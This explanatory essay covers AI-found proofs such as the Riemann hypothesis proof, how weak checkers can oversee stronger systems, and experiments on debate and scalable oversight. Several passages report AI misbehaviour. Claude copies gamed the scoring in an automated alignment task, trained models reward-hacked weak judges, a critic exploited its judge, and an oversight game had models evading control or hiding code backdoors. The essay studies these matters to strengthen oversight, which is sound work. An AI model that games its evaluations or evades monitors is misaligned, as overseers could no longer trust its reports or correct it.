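| Alpöge's original code, 20 November | about 17 million lines | nothing |
| Rubinstein's draft, 22 November | 265 pages | 13 hypotheses |
| Sernau's readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 lines | nothing |
| Sernau's compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 lines | nothing |
| Adriazola's account, by 30 November | 73 pages | the steps it lists as taken on trust |

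At the same one minute per line, the compact edition would take about seven and a half months, though its lines may be harder to follow. Every complete version is still code, and both readable accounts have gaps. But the proof became more than 200 times shorter in five days, so the original was far longer than it had to be.

People can also state some of the main ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge describing the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method shows that a set of numbers has few members by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, and a repeated zero, where the curve flattens out, counts more than once toward that limit. If every zero counts 50 times, there can be at most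 1,000/50 = 20 of them, so the set has at most 20 members.

Mathematicians use derivatives to count repeated zeros, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead used ideas from a simpler problem to try a chain of theta lifts, which are standard constructions for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √*X* links to deal with primes and their powers up to *X*, or 1,000 links when *X* is a million. Alpöge says that this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but that it's hard to see what else the length could have been.

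Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, speak about the proof. The proof therefore seems likely to be intelligible, and experts will probably understand it fairly well within months or a few years. They will have relied heavily on AI, which drafted both of the readable accounts. Once somebody has formalized the steps in such an account, a proof checker can confirm them, but it can't check whether the account has picked out the steps that matter.

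### Results that people absorbed quickly

People have understood some other AI proofs much sooner. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any method of solving 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, must take exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

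The same month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that the running time must grow roughly as the square of the list's length, but the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The paper also gives a slightly faster way to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

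An earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis itself also spread quickly. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude proved that more than 67.25% of the non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line. Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, mostly sent it encouragement such as "keep going". Claude's first 650 ideas failed, and it then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Three weeks after the announcement, Youness Lamzouri of the Université de Lorraine gave a talk on the result in Bonn for mathematicians in general rather than specialists.

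One possible difference is that the two October results are about algorithms. Someone can refute the claim that no fast method exists just by presenting one and showing that it works, and people can try the method on small examples. But the August result, like the full hypothesis, is about infinitely many zeros, and mathematicians still understood it within weeks.

Length probably matters more. It also matters when we start measuring the time taken to understand a proof, because Alman and Vassilevska Williams did much of the work of understanding before they published, while Alpöge released his proof four days after finishing it. A proof that few people understand at first can still become clear later. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini published a nearly complete proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. It took 500 pages, and most mathematicians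 ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the same theorem in six pages in 1824.

Part of an overseer's job is to anticipate what a system will do, but experts who can understand one AI result may still fail to foresee the next. In August, the number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from the methods behind the 67.25% result to the full hypothesis. He may well have been right about those methods, since Alpöge's timeline for his proof begins with a different result, which OpenAI announced in October. A week before the proof, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a solution in about 2035. Claude did no better when asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, which it put at 0.05%.

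### What a proof is for

Some scholars object to calling Alpöge's code a proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have a special place in mathematics because they give people their own reasons to believe a theorem. In principle, anyone with the right training can go through a proof and see that it works. This requires a proof that people can understand and whose ideas they can share. A formal proof guarantees correctness, but people may not be able to understand it or share its ideas.

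They are right that Alpöge's code gave people almost no insight when it appeared. But their objection is about what a proof is for, and even if they are right about that, nobody has a new reason to doubt the theorem. "Empty triumph" also seems too strong for a result that confirmed hundreds of others overnight. Even proofs written by people don't always give mathematicians their own reasons to believe a theorem. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and nearly everyone who uses it trusts other people that it is correct.

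A similar case arose in 1976, when mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and many of their colleagues were unhappy. William Thurston, a leading geometer, discussed the reaction in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought that these colleagues mostly didn't doubt the theorem but wanted to understand why it was true. He believed that the real purpose of the profession was to help people understand mathematics.

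*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who said that the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does, so a proof that passes will very probably satisfy him. He doesn't yet understand the proof, and said that he still has to do that work.

In his 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which McBurnett quotes at length, the mathematician Terence Tao argues that his profession should put less value on proving a theorem first and more on digesting proofs. Digesting a proof includes refereeing it, explaining it, and eventually giving the theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao calls this last stage the most valuable part of the process. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect credit to move from proving theorems to understanding and explaining them. Etingof has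 consulted for Anthropic since July, though he says he held his views before then.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that in early December the institute still hadn't decided whether to pay, because it wrote its rules before anyone expected AI to do such work.

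Tao's proposal also becomes harder to carry out as the number of proofs grows. He expects proofs, now scarce, to become abundant, and De Toffoli and Duede note that OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems in October alone. Hundreds of mathematicians came to hear about the Riemann hypothesis because it was the most famous problem in their subject. Mathematicians might take years to get to an equally long proof of an obscure theorem. People could then fall steadily further behind AI even if they were able to understand each of its results.

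### Does Claude understand its proof?

Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't show whether the system that wrote it understood it, because the kernel would accept the same lines from a system that had found them by luck. A strict checker even makes understanding less necessary, since a system can make many wrong guesses and rely on the checker to reject them. In August, Claude had 650 ideas that failed. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so blind guessing can't produce millions of correct lines, for the same reason that nobody could build Block's table of conversations. Something must have guided the search towards steps that were likely to work.

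Part of that guidance came from Alpöge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have found the proof without a brilliant mathematician guiding it for months. Alpöge says he chose the setting and the two ideas to combine, and Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The August result, on an easier problem, shows that Claude can sometimes manage without an expert.

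The length of the chain of theta lifts is some evidence that Claude grasped a principle. Alpöge credits Claude with the length, though he doesn't credit it alone with the idea of using a chain. Each link imitates the effect of a repeated zero, so a system that understood Stepanov's argument could have worked out how many links the new argument needed. But this evidence comes from Alpöge's short account, and we don't know how Claude arrived at a length of √*X* or how many other lengths it tried first.

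The rewriting is more ambiguous evidence. Queloz and Beckmann count compression as a sign of depth, and Claude helped make the code more than 200 times shorter. But Sernau's editions rewrite the same development, so some of the reduction may have come from removing repetition, which requires less insight than finding a simpler argument. New uses of the method would be stronger evidence. McBurnett reports that within ten days a company called Axiom extended it to whole families of number systems, although this version still depends on three published theorems. The extension shows that the method is more general than its first use, but not how much of that generality Claude saw when it wrote the original.

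Tao calls AI's record on explanation "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. Someone who understands an argument usually knows which parts are interesting. Claude may know this but explain it badly, just as the models that saw picture puzzles often stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid. But on Hills's account, understanding includes being able to explain why a step matters, so a persistent weakness there would count against the claim that Claude understands. Nobody has yet found the right generalization. Alpöge thinks that any real difficulty in a proof is a sign that mathematicians are still using the wrong concepts. If a system supplied better ones, there would be little doubt that it understood.

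A what-if test would be quicker. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares ζ's main symmetry but is not a product over the primes, and some of its non-trivial zeros lie off the line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail for their function at some step. An examiner could ask Claude to find that step and explain why it fails, then use Lean to check much of the answer. The test isn't needed to learn whether the hypothesis is true, but its result would matter to someone deciding how far to trust Claude's reasoning on a question that no proof checker can settle.

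## Theory of how a weaker checker can check a stronger system

The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone understood it, because a computer could check every step. Computer scientists have asked more generally when a weak checker can rely on the work of a much stronger system. Their answers bear on the third premise of the oversight argument, that oversight depends more on understanding than on performance.

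### Finding and checking

A courier has 50 parcels, each weighed very precisely, and wants to load two vans so that both carry exactly the same weight. There are 2⁴⁹ ways to divide the parcels, or about 560 trillion. Some methods can skip most of them, but nobody knows one that stays fast for every large load. Anyone who can add can check a proposed loading, even if they could never have found it themselves, because they only have to add up the weights in each van.

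Computer scientists call a problem "fast" to solve if the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve fast, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution fast. Nobody has proved whether the two are the same, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned a single NP problem, left the question open. Proving that they differ would require ruling out every possible fast method, including those nobody has thought of. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) points out that this alone doesn't make a proof hopeless, since mathematicians have already ruled out every method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop.

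An overseer's job is easy when the system can show her its solution. If the system reports that no equal loading exists, or that its plan is the best possible, it may have no short proof to show her, and she then has to question the system.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful system whose answers may be false. The process must allow a truthful system to convince the checker of a true claim, while giving any system, however powerful, at most a small chance of convincing the checker of a false one.

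Suppose an AI system with a chemical sensor reports that two bottles contain different olive oils, but an inspector can't taste any difference. Behind a screen, she tosses a coin and fills a cup from the left bottle for heads or the right bottle for tails. Then she asks the system which bottle the oil came from. If the oils differ and the sensor works, the system will always be right. If they are the same, the system can only guess, because the oil in the cup would be the same either way. It has a 1/2 chance of guessing right once, and a (1/2)²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of guessing right twenty times in a row.

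The inspector can therefore become almost certain that the oils differ without being able to detect the difference or learning what it is. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) treats this lack of knowledge as an advantage and explores ways to check a system's work without seeing the confidential information behind it. The inspector needs to know very little about oil, but she does have to understand the test well enough to see how it can go wrong. For example, if the left bottle drips and leaves a mark on the cup, the system could pass even if the oils are identical.

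### When the checker is a person

A real inspector also gets tired and makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives conditions under which she can still accept a language model's claim by checking details that she requests. She doesn't look inside the model or rely on its account of how it reached the answer. Such accounts can be wrong, as when Claude described adding 36 and 59 by a method it hadn't used.

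For a person to check a stronger model with these methods, the claim under review must be definitely true or false and must not change during the review. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. The person must have time for enough checks and must carry them out correctly often enough, even if the model words its replies to confuse her.

Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person does it correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that she does. In the worst case, every check she gets wrong lets the false claim through, so its chance of passing is at most

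1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

For the olive oil, *q* is 1/2. If *c* is 0.9, the limit is 0.55 per question, and a false claim has at most about a 1 in 156,000 chance of passing twenty questions. But her mistakes can also make a true claim fail. Even with a perfectly truthful system, the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all twenty is only 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Using five questions raises that to 59%, but it also raises a false claim's maximum chance of passing to 5%. Adding questions lowers both chances, so each question also needs to be easy for her to answer correctly.

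Random questions also save little work when a false claim is wrong in only one place. Zhang and colleagues imagine an organiser who checks a conference schedule against 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If the schedule breaks just one requirement, a random check lands on it 1% of the time. With *c* at 0.9, she would need 332 checks to pass to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%. Checking every requirement twice would be better, because it takes 200 checks and would miss a single broken requirement only 1% of the time, if her mistakes were independent. The olive oil test is efficient because a false claim leads to wrong answers on half of all possible questions. Computer scientists often create the same effect by having the system encode its work so that one wrong step changes a large part of the encoded version.

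Nobody has yet measured whether people can carry out such checks as reliably as the theory requires.

### Debate

A second AI system, rather than a person, could look for the first system's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. Training rewards each system only for winning. If the question is where the judge should go on holiday, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The system that chose Alaska then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because a system that finds a better one can win by naming it.

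Their example of counting prime numbers shows how little the judge may need to know. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, but suppose the first debater, Alice, says there are 173. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if her numbers add up to 173, at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, points to a false one. She must then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A range up to a trillion takes only 40 rounds. The judge has to add, subtract and test one number, but doesn't need to know how to count the primes.

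Irving and colleagues express this in general terms by treating the judge as a fast program *H*. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win on question *q* if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

where *x* is her statement, *y* is Bob's reply, and 1 means that the judge sides with her. With more rounds, perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe that this class is far larger than NP.

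*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob either accepts all the results or points to one step that he says is wrong. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which give the disputed step's location, its result and its two inputs. For the million-step argument that would take an overseer eight years to read, the judge would read 23 bits and spend about a minute on the disputed step, provided the argument's steps are as clear-cut as those of a computation.

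This works only if Bob can find the mistake and wants to point it out. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. Their first model also gave the honest debater an unrealistic amount of time to think. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest system can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. But a dishonest debater may still be able to make an argument whose flaw its opponent can't find. The two systems may also share a blind spot. For example, if two copies of KataGo had debated a Go position in 2022 by playing it out, neither would have tried to attack a ring of stones.

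Debate also needs a judge who can set aside prior beliefs, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a debater could win with a popular falsehood. The judge must also follow reasoning about things they don't understand. Someone who has never heard of a "functor" may be able to see that a conclusion about functors follows from statements both debaters accept, but Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this. In a debate of 100 statements, a judge might understand any three in a row and still lose track of the whole. Irving and colleagues are most doubtful about arguments that use concepts the judge lacks and can't apply mechanically, or that require weighing many kinds of evidence together. For questions that depend on such arguments, the third premise may well be right, because the judge has no simple test to use in place of understanding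 the subject.

Even an honest debater who leads the judge to the right verdict can influence what else she believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is with accurate evidence chosen to also suggest neglected maintenance. The judge would be right about the bridge but might blame the maintenance crew for no good reason. Letting the opponent challenge a persistent slant, as well as individual errors, reduces the problem but gives the judge more to check.

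### Checking one system without an opponent

Debate needs at least one truthful system, and an overseer may not have one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that an overseer can sometimes manage with a single untrusted system. The paper considers tasks that combine many small human judgments into one result, and defines the correct answer for each judgment as the one human experts would give. The system supplies the answers it says the experts would give, and the checker asks the experts about a few of them, chosen at random.

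Spot checks like these work if the task is *robust*, meaning that a small share of wrong answers can't change the result. If the system must falsify more than a share ε of the answers to get a wrong result accepted, the chance that *t* random checks miss every false answer is at most (1 − ε)*ᵗ*. When ε is 10%, 44 checks bring this below 1%. But if the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check them all, and earlier researchers proved that no protocol of this kind can avoid that for every task.

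A long legal contract, the example Liyan Chen and colleagues use to motivate their work, seems to be one of the difficult cases. If one bad clause in 1,000 can ruin the contract, ε is about 0.1%, and the checker would need about 4,600 random checks to reach the same 1% risk. That would save no work over having an expert read the whole contract. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would help with careless judgments, but it wouldn't make a single bad clause easier to find.

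A dishonest system might also adjust its later answers to fit the questions it has already heard. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. After the model has done the work, the checker saves the model's state, asks one question, restores the saved state, and asks the next. The model has no memory of the other questions, so it can't tailor its answers to them. The method doesn't need a truthful system or an opponent, but it does need a robust task. It also fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore, which could be hard to rule out for an AI agent with access to files and the internet.

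In a small test, the task was to take a majority vote of up to 67 million judgments by an image classifier, each based on a few pixels of the same handwritten digit. The checker needed about 76 of those judgments to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the checker could have estimated a simple majority from about as many random judgments, without questioning the system. The method should be more useful when later steps depend on earlier answers, but they haven't tested it on such a task.

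### When the checker is often wrong

In the examples so far, the checker could reliably settle the final point, whether it concerned a prime number or one disputed step. For most work, she has only an imperfect idea of which answers are good. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) calculate how much this worsens the result when a system produces *N* answers and the checker picks the one she scores highest.

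Let *G* be an answer's true quality and *P* the checker's score, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let ρ be the correlation between them. If *G* and *P* together follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, then

*G* = ρ*P* + √(1 − ρ²) *Z*

where *Z* is random noise unrelated to the score. The checker chooses by *P* alone, so the noise in her chosen answer averages out to zero. The expected quality of that answer is therefore ρ times the expected highest score. A perfect checker, with ρ equal to 1, would get the whole of that amount, so an imperfect one gets a fraction ρ of the possible gain.

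A perfect checker choosing from 4,096 answers picks one that is, on average, about 3.6 standard deviations better than a typical answer. A checker whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the answers' true quality should gain about 1.8, and in a simulation she got 50.2% of the perfect checker's gain. She can partly make up for her poor judgment by looking at more answers, but she would need nearly 3,000 to do as well as a perfect checker with 16.

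The formula assumes that the answers are independent and that the checker's mistakes are equally likely to favour any answer. Real checkers have systematic weaknesses, and a search through many answers tends to find them. Reddy M and Karmakar had a checker score short computer programs by the symbols they contained, without running them. As the number of candidates grew from 512 to 2,048, the scores of the chosen programs kept rising while their real quality fell. Programs chosen by running them kept getting better. In a larger experiment, a checker with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the possible gain from 4,096 candidates.

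The formula can also be too pessimistic. When language models judged other models' code, their scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the results of running it, but they achieved 74% of the possible gain when choosing among 32 candidates. They were poor at scoring code in general but fairly good at recognising the best. Ordinary correlation counts every answer equally, but the gain from choosing one answer depends only on which is ranked first.

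Understanding the subject probably helps a checker mainly by making her scores more accurate. Running a program to see whether it works requires no understanding, yet it is more accurate than an expert's opinion, as long as the tests cover what the program is supposed to do.

### What no protocol supplies

The guarantee of every method here covers only a claim that somebody has already stated. In Zhang and colleagues' schedule, back-to-back sessions count as free of conflicts. A speaker could finish at 10:30 in one building and have to start at 10:30 in another that is ten minutes' walk away. The schedule would pass every check, however many the organiser made, because nobody had listed walking time as a requirement. Another AI system could suggest adding it, but someone would still have to decide whether a late start matters more than a longer day.

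Protocols that define the right answer by human judgment have the same limit. If the experts would all approve a harmful contract clause, approval is the correct answer under the protocol, and better questioning only makes it more certain that they would approve it. Zhang and colleagues also exclude questions with no agreed true answer, such as what somebody prefers or which side of a contested issue is right.

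Debaters can tell the holidaymaker about passports and the weather in Bali, but she has to know whether she wants a rest or an adventure. Choosing for a hospital is harder, because the people who decide how many unnecessary operations to accept to avoid one missed bleed are usually not the patients at risk. A proof that the scanning tool meets its specification doesn't show what those patients would want.

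## Experiments with judges weaker than the system they judge

The theory of interactive proofs and debate gives conditions under which a weak judge can rely on a stronger system. In a debate, for example, one system has to find the other's mistake, and the judge has to recognise the mistake once it's pointed out. Only experiments can show how often real judges and models meet such conditions. Researchers usually simulate overseeing superhuman AI by asking a small model, or a person who isn't an expert, to judge a more capable model on questions whose answers they already know.

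### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues tested whether a strong model could learn from a weak one without becoming equally weak. They trained a student model at about GPT-4's level using only the answers of a teacher model at about GPT-2's level. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Theorists have proposed several explanations, including that training stops before the student has absorbed all of the teacher's errors.

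Researchers usually measure success by the *performance gap recovered*. If the teacher scores 60%, and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students of weak teachers still trail models trained on correct answers, and proposes that the students learn when to trust the teacher.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an attempt to have AI improve these methods. Two Anthropic researchers spent a week on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open-weight models. Copies of Claude then raised the figure to 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But Anthropic found that the copies had gamed the scoring in ways it had not anticipated. The gain also vanished in production, according to The Decoder's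 *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

Training of this kind covers only a small part of oversight. The weak teacher never has to detect the student's mistakes, and researchers can measure the student's performance only because they have the correct answers.

### What debate adds

In most early debate experiments, the debaters could read a long text that the judge couldn't see. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people helped judges more than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models could help weaker judges too. But when Kenton and colleagues let the judge see everything the debaters saw that same year, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier benefit probably came from judges learning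 what was in the hidden text.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of each started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy lowered it from 51.3% to 48.8%.

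The gain is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds, because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve, and finished only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups of judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined individual answers into votes weighted by confidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% and consultancy left it at about 60%.

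Debate helped AI judges much less reliably. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one model solve programming problems or abstract puzzles, a copy of it criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation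 is plausible, because a judge is unlikely to gain much from a critic that knows no more than it does, or from claims it doesn't check.

Critiques helped even when the judge was much weaker than the critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. With Pro as the critic, Flash's verdicts improved by 14 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Flash usually couldn't find the rule behind a puzzle, but it could check a claim that a proposed rule failed on a particular grid. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

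The weakest judges may do better still if the advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse. The danger is that two advisers who share a mistake will agree on it.

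### Finding an error and confirming one

Testing an objection is easier for a judge than finding the flaw. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on research-level mathematics in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The model rated an invalid solution as more suspect than a valid one 68% of the time when it judged whole solutions. When it judged one proposed error at a time, it rated a serious error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time.

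Their system therefore has one part that searches a solution for possible errors, section by section, and another that decides whether each is real and serious. It is meant to save experts' time without discarding good work. If a share *p* of the solutions is valid, the number an expert has to read for each valid one that reaches her is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

where *r* is the share of invalid solutions the system rejects and *f* is the share of valid ones it rejects by mistake. Suppose one solution in 100 is valid and the system may wrongly reject 5% of the valid ones. Having the model vote several times on whole solutions removed 35.9% of the invalid ones, so the expert would read about 68 for each valid solution. The two-part system removed 58.0%, which brings the number down to about 45. It also found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that the company's own models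 had missed.

The expert still has to read the solutions that get through, and the system will have removed the ones with the most noticeable errors.

### How success depends on the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well oversight will work as the gap in capability between overseer and system grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a usually stronger Houdini, who tries to evade that control. Each model has an Elo rating for each role, as chess and Go programs do for their games. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9% of games.

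A model also has a *general* rating, which in the paper's first test came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. A general gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11. The same gap may matter much less in a particular game. If each general point added only half a point to a model's rating in either role, and the roles were otherwise evenly matched, the gap would shrink to 200 points and the Guard would win 24% of the time.

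In the paper's model, a player's game rating stays flat at low levels of general ability, then rises in a straight line, then flattens again. Small improvements don't help a player who is still very weak, and further intelligence brings no advantage once the player has mastered the game.

The upper plateau is good news for weak overseers, as one of the paper's test games shows. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next of these numbers, and finally 21, by adding 4 if the opponent adds 1, 3 if the opponent adds 2, and so on. Someone who knows this and moves first can beat a superintelligence. Similarly, if the program that checks each step of a Lean proof is sound, a cleverer author can't get it to accept an invalid step.

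Engels and colleagues then looked at games that resemble oversight more closely, and at a strategy they call *nested* oversight. A trusted model checks one that is only slightly stronger, which becomes the trusted checker of the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have a 70% chance of success have a 49% chance overall. Adding steps makes the difference in strength at each step smaller but creates more chances of failure. The table shows the estimated chance that the whole chain succeeds when the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer.

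| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the hidden villain among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The chances fall further with larger gaps. Even the 51.7% for debate, which looks much safer than the other games, isn't reassuring, because a judge who picked one of two sides at random would be right half the time.

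How each role improves as models become more capable may matter more than these figures. In debate, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters didn't win more often. In Backdoor Code, however, Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did. The stronger Houdinis won more often only because more of their flawed programs ran properly, not because they hid the flaws better. The programs were short and many of the flaws were obvious to people, so the 10% may be a poor guide to sabotage in real software.

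### A different checker instead of a stronger one

A checker can also help by making different mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and then measured how surprising a second model found the answer. The measure of surprise is

exp(−average of log *p*)

where *p* is the probability the second model gave to each word or part of a word in the answer. If it gave a one-word answer a probability of 50%, the surprise is 2. If it gave 2%, the surprise is 50. The second model doesn't have to write anything, so the check is cheap, and it can expose an error that the first model made with complete confidence.

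On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the second model gave wrong answers a lower probability than right ones 73% of the time. The first model was more uncertain about its wrong answers than its right ones only 59% of the time. The check didn't work noticeably better when the two models differed more in ability. Among the selected pairs the paper reports, the best result, 90%, came from OLMo and Qwen, which are about the same size but come from different developers. Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly, and OLMo only 56%.

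A stronger checker did help when models had to recall an answer without a list of options. On trivia questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters recognised a 1-billion-parameter Llama's errors 94% of the time. When it checked a Qwen model of about its own size, it recognised errors 75% of the time, compared with 82% using Qwen's own uncertainty. A checker that has never learned a fact may give the correct answer as low a probability as a wrong one.

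All of these models were small, and the benefit of a different checker may shrink as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. People could therefore be useful checkers because their mistakes differ from those of AI models, even if they make more of them.

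### Errors that survive the judge

Judging becomes harder when a system trains on the judge's verdicts, because training rewards whatever the judge approves, including errors the judge can't see. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the only judge. The judge's approval of Flash's solutions rose while their accuracy fell.

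The team then trained Flash to criticise solutions as well as write them, and showed the judge both. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when Flash trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Accuracy also didn't fall afterwards, which matters most in practice because overseers without the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

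The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it learned to win almost every time by writing very long critiques. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though that limit may exclude objections that take longer to explain.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that similar pressure will make AI-written safety research hard to review. They focus on work that has no clear test of success and that people misjudge in systematic ways, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new system is safe. If training rewards research that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers miss.

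Suppose a system makes 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of one half and 20% of the other, so they catch 55. If training removes exactly those 55, 45 remain, and the reviewers would catch only about 28% of them. The system now makes fewer than half as many errors, but a clean review is much weaker evidence that its work is sound.

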